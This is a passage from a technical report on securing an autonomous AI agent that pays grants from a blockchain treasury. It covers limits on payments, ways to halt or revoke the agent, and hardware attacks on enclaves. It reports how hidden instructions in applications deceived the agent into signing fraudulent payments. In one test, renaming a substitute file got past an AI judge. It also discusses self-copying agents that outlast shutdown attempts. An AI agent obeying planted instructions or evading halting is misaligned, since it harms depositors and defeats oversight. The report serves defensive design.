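For the first two attacks, the key was in the keystore even in the runs without the checks, and 18 of 108 attempts still succeeded, so protecting the key is not enough. No attack succeeded in the 144 runs with the checks, but the true success rate for attacks like these could be as high as 2.6%.

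The judge did much worse than the fixed rules. In one test, where the judge was the only protection, the user asked the agent to sign contract.txt. The judge stopped all 60 attempts when the attack substituted a file called appendix_b.txt, but none after Sambrook and Sovio renamed the substitute contract_v2_final_approved.txt. With the new name, the attack succeeded in 44 of 60 runs, compared with 45 of 60 without the judge. A second model would therefore be a weak safeguard for the example agent, since a fraudster can give his charity any plausible name.

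The tests are also limited because the researchers designed both the system and the goals of the main attacks, and they didn't consider a compromised operating system or physical attacks on the device. Most runs used a software imitation of a keystore. The system sends a request to a person if the user hasn't approved the document in advance, but no person took part in the tests. Instead, the test software automatically approved the harmless requests and let the harmful ones expire. The 0% that the researchers also report for this case therefore shows that the system waits for an answer, but doesn't show whether a person would give the right one.

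The delays would be acceptable for grants. A signature took about 10 milliseconds with the software keystore and 350 with a real security chip, and the judge added about a second. When 20 agents used the chip at once, 67 of 100 requests failed.

Sambrook and Sovio suggest the same method for payments, with the user fixing the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. The example agent could do part of this if its application form had separate fields for the amount and address, and ordinary code recorded them before the model read the rest. The model could then only accept or reject the request. Hidden text could no longer redirect the library's grant or turn $6,000 into $10,000, but it could still get the fraudster's own request accepted.

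Algithami's survey from January 2026 is much broader, drawing on 317 works and comparing more than 20 systems on 13 points, including who holds the key, how the system enforces its rules and how users recover from failures. It distinguishes five levels of involvement, from agents that only read blockchain data to agents that sign by themselves or work in groups. It describes threshold signing, which splits the key, as a response to key theft. The keystore experiment shows why anyone choosing a system should look at its rules as well as who holds the key, since a deceived agent can still request a signature when the key is split.

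The survey also calls for a standard record of each policy decision, so that outsiders can check why a system allowed a transaction. The keystore prototype has only an ordinary log, which an intruder could edit. A smart account is better because the blockchain permanently records each payment, but it doesn't record why the model chose that applicant.

### Lost usefulness and tired approvers

Every rule also blocks some good payments. A grant agent is useful partly because it can find people nobody has funded before, but under the example policy each new recipient has to wait for a group of signers and then another 72 hours. Sambrook and Sovio cite the AgentDyn benchmark, in which each of ten defences against hidden instructions was either insecure or too restrictive. Their own system completed all 20 harmless tasks that the models attempted, but the tasks were simple, and approval was automatic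 instead of coming from a person.

The rules on what an agent may sign can be looser if people must approve unusual payments. One developer in Hu and colleagues' study recommends human "counselors" who can veto risky actions. But someone who receives dozens of routine requests a day may start signing without reading them. Security researchers call this approval fatigue, and an attacker can cause it by triggering many requests. The keystore prototype doesn't limit the number of requests.

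No one seems to have published a measurement of approval fatigue among people who co-sign an agent's payments. Sambrook and Sovio discuss the risk but don't test it. In the Bybit theft, the signers skipped the full check on their devices, but an altered website had also deceived them, so the case doesn't show that fatigue was to blame.

The threshold for human approval determines how much the approvers have to read. With a cap of $50,000 a day, the example agent can make at most four payments above $10,000, which one person can check properly. If the threshold were $1,000, up to 49 payments a day would need approval. Fraudulent requests that never get paid don't count towards the cap, so the fund should also limit how many requests reach the approvers each day. Approvers should read the application itself, because a deceived model may write a misleading summary.

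The fund can also test its approvers by occasionally sending them an obviously bad application from a listed address that the fund controls. If the grants officer signs half of these, requiring his signature probably stops no more than half of the real frauds, which are harder to recognise.

If the approvers sign everything, the cap and the list still apply. The depositors should therefore base the cap on how much they could bear to lose before someone notices. If a person reviews the payments once a week, a cap of $50,000 a day puts up to $350,000 at risk.

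## Halting the agent and recovering its assets

Suppose the fraudster with several listed charities is collecting $50,000 a day from the example agent. When a depositor notices, somebody has to halt the agent. Halting it could mean any of five acts, some of which would not stop the payments.

### Five ways to halt an agent

| Act | Who can do it | How fast | What keeps working | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
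| Stop the machine | The host, or the customer who rents the machine | Seconds to minutes | Copies on other machines, and the key's power over the treasury | Start it again |
| Refuse keys at the next start | The owner of the DstackApp contract | One transaction, plus any timelock | Enclaves that already have the key | Put the hash back on the list |
| Revoke the agent's key at its smart account | The account's owner, or anyone with a pause role | One transaction | The program, and any other accounts it uses | Register the key again |
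| Freeze the assets | The company that issues the token, or whoever can pause the treasury's contract | From minutes to however long the company takes to decide | The program and its key | Whoever froze them has to lift the freeze |
| Cut off the model or data | The provider, or whoever pays the bill | Almost at once | The key, and any code that doesn't need the service | Restore access |

The host can always stop the machine. dstack's *Security Model* lists this as a risk and recommends running copies with several providers. The copies protect against accidents, but anyone who wants to halt the agent then has to find every one. The customer can stop and restart a machine with the commands in Phala's *Command* reference. Deletion is permanent, and Phala's *Delete CVM* warns that it destroys the data, which an investigator may still need.

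Running out of money also stops an agent. Phala, for example, automatically suspends customers on post-paid plans when a payment fails. But *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent by adding money to its wallet, even decades later.

The example treasury consists of a dollar-linked token, and the companies that issue such tokens can often freeze an address. A freeze works even if a thief has the agent's key, but it also stops the depositors from withdrawing.

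Cutting off services stops many of today's agents. A developer at a blockchain gaming studio told Hu and colleagues that most agents fail without their data feeds or model access, but that an agent written entirely as smart contracts is hard to stop "without pausing the entire network". The example agent runs its own model inside the enclave, so it may depend on few outside services. A thief who has copied the key can use it without the model.

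For the example agent, revoking the key at the smart account is the best of the five options, because it takes one transaction and depositors can still withdraw. Revocation would be impossible if the money were at an ordinary address. As *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out, the blockchain's rules give nobody a way to disable a crypto wallet.

Revocation also helps against the agents that Qu and colleagues consider, which earn money, rent servers and copy themselves. Stopping machines defeats such an agent only if people shut down copies faster than it starts them. If it starts five a day and hosts shut down three, the number grows by two a day. If all the copies sign with the same key, revoking that key cuts them all off from the treasury at once. An agent that had already moved the money elsewhere would escape this, which is another reason for the list of approved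 recipients.

### Why a running enclave keeps its key

The owner of the DstackApp contract might instead remove the hash of the agent's current version, 2d84. According to Phala's guide to emergencies, the KMS then "immediately stops dispatching keys" to that version. The fraudster would still get his next payment.

In dstack, the KMS reads the contract when a virtual machine starts and requests its keys. After that, the guest agent, a helper program inside the same virtual machine, holds the keys. The example agent gets its wallet key from this helper, so signing a payment involves neither the KMS nor the contract.

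This conclusion is an inference from the start-up procedure, because Phala's emergency guide doesn't mention machines that are already running. Phala's instructions for a leaked root key do cover them, and require the operator to find every application that received keys, replace the affected keys and restart the applications. Anyone revoking a single version should plan similar steps.

If the host stops the machine before the owner removes the hash, someone can restart the old version and it will get its key again. With a 72-hour timelock on the contract, the depositors have to rely on the host to keep the machine off for those three days. If the agent uses a key sealed to its own machine, removing the hash may have no effect even after a restart, because the agent doesn't need the KMS.

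Removing a machine from the approved list has the same weakness, since dstack also checks that list at start-up. The list can also halt an agent by accident. According to Phala's *Device Management*, a firmware or processor update can change the machine's ID. If the host installs a routine security update and restarts the machine, the KMS may no longer recognise it. If the owner then has to wait 72 hours to approve the new ID, the agent is down for at least that long.

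### Permissions that expire

The owner can close this gap by giving the agent's key an expiry date at the smart account and renewing it only while the code is still approved. For the example agent:

1. The smart account accepts the agent's key for the next 24 hours.
2. Every 12 hours, the agent sends a new attestation to a renewal service.
3. The service checks that the hash in the attestation is still on the DstackApp contract's list.
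4. If it is, the service tells the smart account to accept the key for another 24 hours.

Once the owner removes 2d84, the service stops renewing. The key loses its power over the treasury within 24 hours, even if the enclave never restarts and the host refuses to help.

Under the existing cap of $50,000 in any 24 hours, a one-hour permission allows the same maximum loss as the longer one, because the agent could pay out the full amount in the first hour. Shorter permissions would reduce that loss only if the contract also had an hourly limit. The longer permission lets the agent keep operating through an interruption of at least 12 hours in the renewal service.

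If the interruption lasts longer, the agent stops paying although nothing is wrong with it. The owner could avoid this by letting the key keep working whenever the service is unreachable, but then an attacker could keep a revoked agent running by knocking the service offline. For a grant fund, a few days of late payments are a smaller problem than a revoked agent that keeps running. An agent that has to repay a loan by a deadline might need a second service.

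An owner who uses two services to renew the agent's permission must decide whether one renewal is enough or both are required. If one is enough, the agent keeps running when either service is down, but a corrupt service can keep a revoked agent running. If both are required, a corrupt service can't do that alone, but an outage at either stops the agent. Neither service can make a payment or approve code.

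Revoking the key on the smart account also locks out the repaired agent, because an update leaves the key unchanged. If the old version was only buggy, the owner can shut it down and register the same key again. If an attacker took over the old enclave, they may have copied the key, so the new version needs a different one.

The developer should deploy the repaired version under a new application ID. Changing only the key derivation path wouldn't be enough, because the attacker could have asked the old enclave's helper for the new path's key as well. The smart account still holds the treasury, but the agent loses access to its encrypted memory. Phala's *Updating with Onchain KMS* explains that stored data remains readable through updates because its key also depends on the application ID. The developer would first have to get a small program approved under the old ID to export the list of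 past grants.

### What a slow decision costs

The smart account lets an attacker take at most $50,000 in any 24 hours. The largest loss is therefore

    $50,000 × number of 24-hour periods begun before the payments stop

| Response | Largest loss if someone notices at once | Largest loss if someone notices after a week |
|---|---|---|
| A pause within one hour | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| A change with a 72-hour timelock | $150,000 | $500,000 |
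| A nine-day DAO vote | $450,000 | $800,000 |

The last two rows assume that the decision stops the payments. If the DAO votes only to remove a hash and nobody restarts the machine, the losses continue after day nine.

A fast pause saves $400,000 compared with a vote, however long the fraud has been running. But if people review the payments only once a week, most of the loss happens before anyone considers a pause. The fund should put at least as much effort into noticing fraud as into stopping it quickly, for instance by having someone review the day's payments every evening.

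These figures depend on the cap. Without it, an attacker could take the whole $10 million before anyone had read the first alert.

### Few people to pause, many to approve

A mistaken pause does much less harm than a mistaken approval. If somebody halts the example agent for a week without good reason, up to $350,000 in grants arrives late, but the money is still in the treasury. If somebody approves malicious code, the depositors may lose far more, up to the full $10 million if the same people can also loosen the payment limits. It makes sense to let one person pause the agent but require several people to approve any change to its code or limits.

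For the example agent, the rule could work like this:

- Any one of three people can suspend the agent's key at the smart account for seven days.
- Four of the six multisig signers can end the pause early or extend it.
- New code, new recipients and higher limits still need four signatures and a 72-hour wait.
- A pause doesn't stop depositors from withdrawing, and doesn't stop anyone from cancelling a change that is waiting in the timelock.

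The pause lasts seven days to leave time for a repair. If the signers need a day to read the new code and the timelock adds three more, a 72-hour pause would end a day before the repair took effect.

Suppose again that each person has a 5% chance a year of losing a key to a thief. If three people can each pause the agent, the chance that a thief gets at least one of their keys in a year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and that thief can delay some grants. If any one of the three could also approve code and change the limits alone, the expected loss would be about $1.4 million a year.

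Hu and colleagues interviewed the creator of a blockchain social app, who suggested a group that could co-sign an agent's upgrades or freeze it. The same people can do both, as long as a freeze needs fewer signatures than an upgrade does.

One of the three could also be a program that watches the payments and pauses the agent when, say, five charities registered at the same address receive grants on one day. A program reacts within seconds. Its key has to stay online, where thieves can reach it more easily, but that risk is acceptable because the key can only pause the agent.

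### How someone could abuse the pause

The simplest abuse is to pause the agent repeatedly. To limit this, the contract can allow each keyholder one pause every 90 days. A thief with one stolen key could then stop the agent for seven days out of 90, and a thief with all three keys could stop it for 21. But a keyholder who has used his pause on a false alarm has to ask one of the others to respond to a real attack.

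A person with a pause key might demand money to lift the pause. He has little to bargain with, since the pause ends by itself after a week and four signers can lift it sooner. If the pause had no time limit and only he could end it, he could block the grants until he was paid.

A depositor with a pause key might pause the agent and withdraw her money to escape grants that the agent has already promised. The fund can prevent this by moving the amount of each grant into a separate account as soon as the agent approves it. Depositors can't withdraw from that account, and the money stays there until the pause ends.

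A thief could also misuse a pause that blocked withdrawals. Suppose he has deceived the signers into approving malicious code, and depositors notice during its 72-hour wait and try to withdraw their funds. He could pause the account to lock them in until the code takes effect. The rule above exempts withdrawals for this reason.

A thief who controls four signers would want to remove the people who can trigger a pause, so removing one of them should also take 72 hours, and that person should still be able to trigger a pause during that time. The thief could lift the pause with his four signatures, but that wouldn't let him install new code or raise the cap any faster.

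### Recovering the key of a dead enclave

An enclave can also fail when nobody wants to halt the agent. A KMS or a smart account can then restore access to the money, but an agent that created its own key and keeps its money at an ordinary address has neither.

Phala and Fairblock, a project that runs a network for joint decryption, describe a backup for such agents:

1. The enclave creates the key and encrypts it so that machines in Fairblock's network can decrypt it only by working together.
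2. At regular intervals, the enclave sends the encrypted key to a smart contract. Each message also serves as a sign of life.
3. If the messages stop for a set period, the contract lets an address chosen in advance request the key.
4. Fairblock's machines decrypt the key together without any of them seeing the whole of it.
5. The key goes to a new enclave or to "a designated recovery endpoint".

The last option could be an ordinary computer. In that case, whoever controls the chosen address can take the $10 million after one period of silence, so depositors should vet that person as carefully as anyone who approves code. Phala suggests a backup administrator or a governance module for this role. It published the design with code developers can try but without test results.

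The description doesn't specify the length of the period. A month would be reasonable for the example agent, though up to $1.5 million in grants would be late by then. With a period of one day, an ordinary outage could release the key.

An enclave that has been silent for a month may still be intact. Sending a message to a blockchain costs a small fee, so an agent that runs out of coins for fees will fall silent even if everything else works. The host can also disconnect the machine, and a host working with the owner of the recovery address could do so, wait a month and split the $10 million. A deliberate halt stops the messages too. If the depositors halt the agent and then argue for five weeks about what to do, the owner of the recovery address becomes entitled to the key in the meantime.

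If the old enclave turns out to be still running, both it and the recovery address have the key. Nobody can revoke either copy if the key controls an ordinary address.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a related danger in a fictional Ethereum standard from 2035, under which agents pass to an heir when their owner dies. In one attack, a man buys false death certificates and has a living woman's agents transferred to himself. The imagined defence is to require several independent witnesses and delay the transfer so that the owner has time to prove she is alive.

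Nobody has tested these measures on a real system, but a similar objection period would help the example agent. After a month of silence, the contract could announce the request and wait another week. If the agent had only run out of coins, it could object once someone topped up its wallet. The depositors should be able to object too, in case the agent's host has unplugged it.

A stronger protection is to release the key only to an enclave that runs approved code. The person at the recovery address could then restart the agent but would never see its key. TEE_HEE's release of its passwords after seven days, which Suzuki describes as a recovery window, had neither protection. It was due to happen whether or not the agent was still running.

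### What builders told researchers about stopping agents

The interview study by Hu and colleagues is useful evidence on how builders think about halting agents, but it is small. The researchers interviewed 13 people for 60 to 90 minutes each and analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from one Ethereum summit in 2025. They recruited many participants through referrals from earlier ones, which they acknowledge may have led them to people with similar backgrounds. Most participants were developers or founders.

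Such a study can show that a practice or worry exists, but not how common it is or whether anyone's stop mechanism works. Even a random sample of 13 projects would have a 25% chance of missing a problem that affects one project in ten.

One participant, a developer at a cloud provider, said that in the Spore.fun experiment the server stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas (2025)* reports that an agent in the experiment can produce two "children" once its token reaches a set valuation, and that agents that do badly disappear.

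The rule measures popularity with investors, so it would be a poor safety device for a grant fund. It lets an agent that defrauds people profitably keep running, and it can shut down an honest agent because investors lose interest or someone deliberately sells its token for two weeks. The rule also takes two weeks to trigger, during which the example agent could lose $700,000.

Hu and Rong write that nobody, including the original developers, can terminate a Spore.fun agent once it is running. That seems to contradict the developer's account. Both could be true if the server applies the rule automatically and the developers have no way to stop an agent at will. But somebody operates the server, and according to dstack's documentation, a host can shut down an enclave. Neither study reports a case in which the rule stopped an agent.

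Another developer at a cloud provider said it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good. An attestation can show that a program is running, but nothing comparable shows that no copy is running anywhere. Someone may have kept the agent's files, and the KMS will give the key to any approved copy on an approved machine.

A forgotten copy of the example agent might still be running somewhere, but the developer can prove that the smart account is empty and no longer accepts the agent's key. To do this, he returns the money to the depositors, removes the key from the account, takes every hash off the DstackApp contract's list, and gives up ownership of both contracts. Anyone can check these steps on the blockchain.

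### The kill-switch dilemma

Hu and colleagues see a dilemma in whether to give these agents a kill switch. People put agents in enclaves so that no human can interfere with them. A kill switch would let some human interfere again, but without one there may be no way to stop an agent that goes wrong.

The builders had good reasons for wanting no pause switch. One said that investors trust an agent with its own keys because no person can suddenly sell off the funds. Another liked that an agent carries out a policy without anyone having to get up at night to sign. A switch also creates a risk of censorship. If the example agent funds a newspaper that a government dislikes, the government could stop the funding by pressuring one person to pause the agent.

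The argument for a switch to halt the agent is that language models make mistakes and attackers can plant false memories in them. An enclave protects an agent from interference even when the agent has been deceived. One participant compared deploying such agents to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database".

The scattered responsibility that Hu and Rong describe in *Sovereign Agents* also makes it unclear who should act. In their account, the companies that own the cables carry encrypted traffic they can't read, the blockchain's operators process every valid transaction, and the host can't see what the enclave is doing. Each can reasonably say that somebody else is responsible for the agent's behaviour. Hu and Rong conclude that traditional oversight breaks down and suggest studying collective decisions and economic pressure instead. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how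 often this happens.

Their account fits an agent with copies at many independent hosts better than one on a single rented machine, where the host can turn it off. But that host may not know when to do so. The depositors are more likely to know, because they can see every payment on the blockchain, but they may have no way to stop the agent.

The dilemma is less severe if the switch can only pause the agent. The person who holds it can't take the money, change the code or choose who gets a grant, so investors who worry about theft take on little risk by accepting it. The risk is greater for those who worry about censorship. They could require two people in different countries to agree on a pause, though this would slow the response to fraud.

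It may still be hard to find anyone willing to hold the power to halt an agent. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his team hadn't launched an agent's coin but remained legally responsible for whatever the agent did because "we control its liveliness". That was his own understanding of the law, but a developer who believes it has a reason to give up the power to halt the agent, even if depositors would be safer if he kept it. Expiring permissions help if a person has to approve each renewal, because if everyone responsible for the agent abandons it, nobody renews its key and it stops making payments within a day.

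## When the enclave hardware is broken

The people who control the example agent's updates all rely on a single check by the KMS, which releases the agent's key only to a machine with a valid attestation for approved code. Someone who breaks the enclave hardware may be able to forge that attestation or read the key from a running machine, and wouldn't need a vote or a signature to do either.

### What each stolen key is worth

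A thief who reads the **agent key** from memory can immediately sign payments from any computer. If the $10 million is at an ordinary address, the thief can take all of it.

A chip signs its attestations with its **attestation key**. A thief who has this key can sign a false attestation that an ordinary computer is an enclave running 2d84, the approved version of the agent. The KMS finds 2d84 on its list and sends him the agent's key. Even if token holders debated 2d84 for nine days and signers read every line, their review doesn't prevent this, because the thief never runs the code they approved.

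The list of approved machines may still stop a thief who has stolen an attestation key. As Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor*, the chip manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one particular chip, so a forged attestation still identifies the machine the key came from. If the agent's contract lists three machines in guarded data centres, a key stolen from any other machine should be useless, provided that the KMS takes the machine's identity from the certificate. If the owner has set the contract to accept any machine, one attestation key stolen from any machine is enough for the attack to work.

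The **root key** of the KMS is worth the most, because its holder can calculate the keys of every application that the KMS serves.

### Three physical attacks from 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks in which someone opens a server and inserts a small device, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Hardware | Cost of the equipment | What the attacker gets |
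|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Access to protected memory, and possibly Intel attestation keys |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5, the newer type of memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD enclave |

Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and the other two attacks come from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. According to Intel (2025), the first two attacks involve third-generation Xeon server chips, and TEE.fail involves the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6.

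The attacks exploit a trade-off in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel's enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only a small amount of memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel gave up the stronger protection when it raised the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

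Suppliers of enclave software had often dismissed physical attacks as too expensive for anyone outside a laboratory, and an earlier study put the cost at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their device from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the WireTap attack took under 45 minutes and the TEE.fail attack about 15.

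The TEE.fail results bear most directly on the example agent. Chuang and colleagues stole an attestation key from an Intel machine with the highest trust rating, meaning its firmware was fully up to date. They used the key to break the guarantees that Intel's enclaves give applications built on dstack. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, so a customer would have believed that a model was running on a protected GPU when it was unprotected. A depositor who checks both the Intel and NVIDIA reports, as the procedure for loading a model requires, could therefore approve a machine that protects neither the key nor the model.

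On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a running enclave. An agent's wallet key is a signing key, so a host could steal it without forging anything.

The closest parallel to a stolen KMS root key is the attack on Secret, a blockchain that runs private contracts in enclaves. All of its validators, the machines that run the network, share a single master key. The researchers obtained that key by reading one machine's memory, which gave them access to every private contract. WireTap had already achieved a similar result on Secret's test network with a forged attestation. It also worked against Crust, a storage network. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could fake the proofs that a machine there was storing its customers' files. These were demonstrations, and none of the accounts describes a real theft.

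### How manufacturers and projects replied

Intel and AMD said their products were never meant to withstand an attacker with physical access. After TEE.fail, Intel repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it doesn't plan to provide mitigations, for the same reason. Neither company could fully repair existing servers anyway. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. In September 2026, Sakurai called it unrealistic to wait for new hardware that solves the problem.

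Flashbots replied that the attack on BuilderNet, its system for assembling Ethereum blocks, had used a laboratory copy. The live system admits only approved operators on approved clouds and checks their internet addresses. This is a reasonable defence, but it requires trust in the clouds and the approval process, which attestation alone was supposed to make unnecessary.

After WireTap, Phala announced that it was moving away from SGX, Intel's older kind of enclave, and said dstack was unaffected because it didn't use SGX. That was correct for WireTap, but TEE.fail then broke Intel's newer TDX, which dstack does use.

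According to the Ritual engineer's post, every network that published a response either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them afterwards. Secret, for example, now lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join automatically, while other machines need a place on a list or a governance vote. Projects can also be exposed through a supplier. The post names several that relied on Automata, a service that checks attestations on blockchains. Automata's test network had accepted a forged attestation.

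### A break in 2026 that needs no physical access

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) showed that a host can steal an AMD processor's attestation secret using software alone. The paper demonstrated this on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with AMD's current enclave technology. An attacker with the secret can forge attestations for any firmware version, including those AMD releases later.

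The attack first runs unauthorised code on the security processor inside the chip, then extracts the secret. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step a legacy attack that firmware from 2021 already prevents. When Shen and Qin reported the second step, AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because an attacker has to complete the first step before attempting the second.

That reply does little to solve the problem for a KMS. The host controls the machine's firmware, so he can reinstall the vulnerable version, steal the secret, and then sign attestations with the newest version number. A KMS that requires up-to-date firmware would accept these forgeries. Since no update can remove a secret that somebody has already copied, the safest course for the example agent is to refuse all Milan processors, or to accept only ones whose host the depositors trust with the key.

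Updates can fix other flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates from November and December 2025 and the minimum version that an attestation should report for each processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from the same two months for another flaw. A patch protects the agent only if the KMS refuses machines without it, because otherwise a dishonest host can leave it out.

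### Guarded data centres and open networks

A valid attestation identifies the processor model, the firmware version and the code, but as Flashbots notes, it contains no evidence of where the machine is. The $1,000 device is therefore much more dangerous on a network that anyone may join, where an attacker can buy a server, attach the device at home and take as long as he needs. In a large cloud provider's data centre, he would have to get himself and his equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, or bribe an employee.

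Guards don't stop the provider itself. The Ritual engineer warns that a government can order a cloud company to hand over data and forbid it to tell the customer. In 2023, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and usually come with such a ban. Guards also don't stop an attack like Shen and Qin's, which an administrator could carry out remotely.

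To restrict the agent to guarded machines, the KMS needs evidence of who controls each one:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud attestation | The cloud company, by its signature | Only that company's machines qualify, and not every cloud provides it |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner, who signs the machine's identifier | Only for Intel enclaves |
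| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that issues certificates for its machines | Depends on the organisation's own security |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance whose members inspect machines | Slow, because people have to visit them |

The Ritual engineer found that Microsoft vouched for its cloud machines in this way, but Google did not for ordinary confidential virtual machines. Google publishes the firmware it uses, so somebody could run it on their own machine and get an attestation that looked the same. Amazon signs its own attestations, but its Nitro enclaves don't encrypt memory, so they don't protect against an Amazon employee with physical access. The post describes Intel's endorsements as unfinished, but Sakurai reports that Intel has since shipped them with its attestation software.

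Sakurai's own design works with enclaves from Intel, AMD and Arm. An organisation can withdraw a machine's certificate as soon as it sells the machine or suspects tampering. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. Sakurai tested the Arm version only with an emulator, and works for the company that developed the design. All these methods can also fail if somebody approves a machine without looking closely at where it is.

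Restricting which machines qualify makes the system less open, because whoever keeps the list can exclude people. If only three large clouds qualify, those three companies can stop the example agent, and a government that dislikes a newspaper the agent funds can pressure them to do so. Including smaller hosts in other countries would spread that risk, but the depositors would then have to judge the physical security of each one.

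More hosts also don't make a secret safer. If twenty operators run the same calculation, one honest operator can notice a wrong answer. If all twenty hold the agent's key, a single dishonest one can steal it. With a 1% chance of theft at each host, the chance that at least one leaks the key is

    1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A sensible compromise for the example agent is two or three approved machines in guarded data centres, run by different companies in different countries. Only one should be running at a time, and the spares don't hold the key until they start.

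### Repairing the arrangement after a break

Suppose researchers announce that the example agent's processor leaks its attestation key. If the treasury is in a smart account, someone with a pause key should first suspend the agent's key. The repair then has four steps:

1. **Stop releasing keys to affected hardware.** The owner of the DstackApp contract removes the affected machines from its list. The KMS operator makes the KMS reject the vulnerable processors or firmware, including on its own machines.
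2. **Move to sound machines.** The KMS and the agent start again on unaffected hardware. If a firmware update fixes the flaw, the old machines may be usable once they have it.
3. **Replace the root key.** The KMS generates a new root key on the sound machines and stops accepting the old one once the applications have moved their data.
4. **Create a new agent key and transfer the assets.** The KMS calculates the key from the new root key. The agent publishes a new attestation, the depositors check it, and the money or the signing permission moves to the new key.

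If the KMS generated the new root key before the move, the thief could steal it from the same vulnerable machines. If the KMS created the new agent key before replacing the root key, a thief with the old root key could calculate the new agent key.

If a timelock also applies to removals, the KMS keeps trusting the affected machines until the wait is over. Enclaves that are already running keep their keys, so the host or the customer has to shut them down.

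The second step depends on the flaw. A newer AMD processor would be a better choice after the software attack on Milan, but buying another server would have helped little after TEE.fail, because the researchers found that the attack affects nearly all server enclaves on sale. In that case, a "sound machine" is one that an attacker is unlikely to have touched. For second-hand or suspect Intel machines, the Ritual engineer's post describes a factory reset that gives the machine a new identifier. Endorsements of the old identifier no longer match, so attestations forged under the old identity should fail the ownership check.

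The developer often doesn't control the third step. If the agent uses a shared KMS, the supplier has to replace the root key for all its customers at once, and they all have to move their funds. A developer with a separate KMS can act sooner but has to do the work himself. If the thief copied the agent's encrypted memory before the key was replaced, he can still read it with the old key, so applicants should be told that their applications may have leaked.

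The developer can rehearse all four steps with a copy of the agent that holds $100. He may find that the spare machine isn't on the approved list, or that nobody knows who can order a new root key.

### A leaked address and a replaceable key

If the money is at an ordinary address, a new key has a new address, and the old key still controls the old one. Neither the developer nor the KMS can make the blockchain reject the old key's signatures, and nobody can make the thief delete his copy.

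The agent therefore has to move the money before the thief does. If both send a transaction at the same moment, the one with the higher fee will often go first. The thief can prepare in advance, while the depositors may need days to learn that anything is wrong. Even if the agent moves the money first, the old address remains unsafe. If a school returned an unspent $8,000 grant to that address next year, the thief could take it.

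It may also be impossible for anyone to start the transfer, because only the agent's enclave holds the key and its current code may not include a command to move everything. Adding one requires an update, which the signers would have to approve and the timelock would delay. The developer should include such a command from the start, with the destination fixed in the code and several signatures needed to trigger it. The destination could be a multisig whose members keep their keys in ordinary hardware wallets, outside the affected enclaves.

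A smart account avoids the race, because its owner can replace the agent's key without moving the $10 million. The school's refund also arrives safely. The owner's keys have to come from outside the agent's KMS, because otherwise the thief could remove the legitimate key and register his own.

### Splitting the root key

On Secret, breaking into one machine was enough to get the master key. A KMS that splits its root key so that any three of five machines can use it doesn't have that weakness, as long as the machines fail separately.

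If each of the five machines has an independent 1% chance of being broken into, a thief has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of collecting three shares. If the machines all use the same processor, and there is also a 1% chance of a flaw in it that opens all five, the risk rises about a thousandfold, to about 1%.

A physical attack has to be repeated on each machine, so using different hosting companies and buildings gives some protection even if the processors are identical. If one company hosts all five machines, its employees can attack them one after another. A software attack like the one on Milan doesn't require physical access. Forged attestations could be worse. If the KMS gave a share to any machine with a valid attestation, a thief with one stolen attestation key could pose as three machines and collect three shares. The KMS can prevent this by requiring each machine to have its own approved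 identity.

A split root key also doesn't protect the example agent from a false copy of itself. If a thief presents a convincing attestation for 2d84, three honest KMS machines will calculate the agent's key and send it to him. Once the real agent has received its key, the whole key is in one machine's memory, where the agent's host may be able to read it. To protect the agent's key as well, the agent would need threshold signing, with shares of the key on machines run by different hosts.

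### Using enclaves from different vendors

*Dstack* lists dependence on a single vendor as one of the main weaknesses of current enclave systems. Adding a second vendor can make the example agent safer or less safe, depending on how the developer uses it.

If the agent can run on either an Intel or an AMD machine, and both can receive the full key, an attacker can choose whichever is easier to break. If a payment needs one key share from each machine, the attacker has to break both. Suppose each vendor has a 2% chance a year of a break that reaches the agent. The last column adds a 1% chance of an attack that works on both vendors' hardware.

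| Arrangement | Separate flaws only | With a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Intel only | 2% | 3.0% |
| Either vendor can hold the full key | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Both vendors have to sign | 0.04% | 1.0% |

These percentages are invented, but the shared flaw is realistic. Battering RAM and TEE.fail each worked against Intel and AMD, because the two companies encrypt memory in a similar way. A host who keeps both machines in one room could attack them with much the same equipment.

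TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel machines, while the AMD attack extracted keys from an application. Shen and Qin's attack works only on AMD. A pair of enclaves, one Intel and one AMD, with different hosts would have been safe from an attacker with only one of these methods and access to only one machine.

Using two machines takes more work, because their measurements differ and the approvers have to check and approve both for every update. It also causes more outages, because the agent can't pay anyone while either machine is down. These outages are tolerable for grants that can wait a day.

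### Limiting what one key controls

If either of those measures fails, the treasury's smart account still limits the loss, because its rules don't depend on an enclave. The daily cap and the recipient list apply even to a thief with the agent's key, so someone who isn't on the list gets nothing, and a dishonest grant recipient gets at most $50,000 a day.

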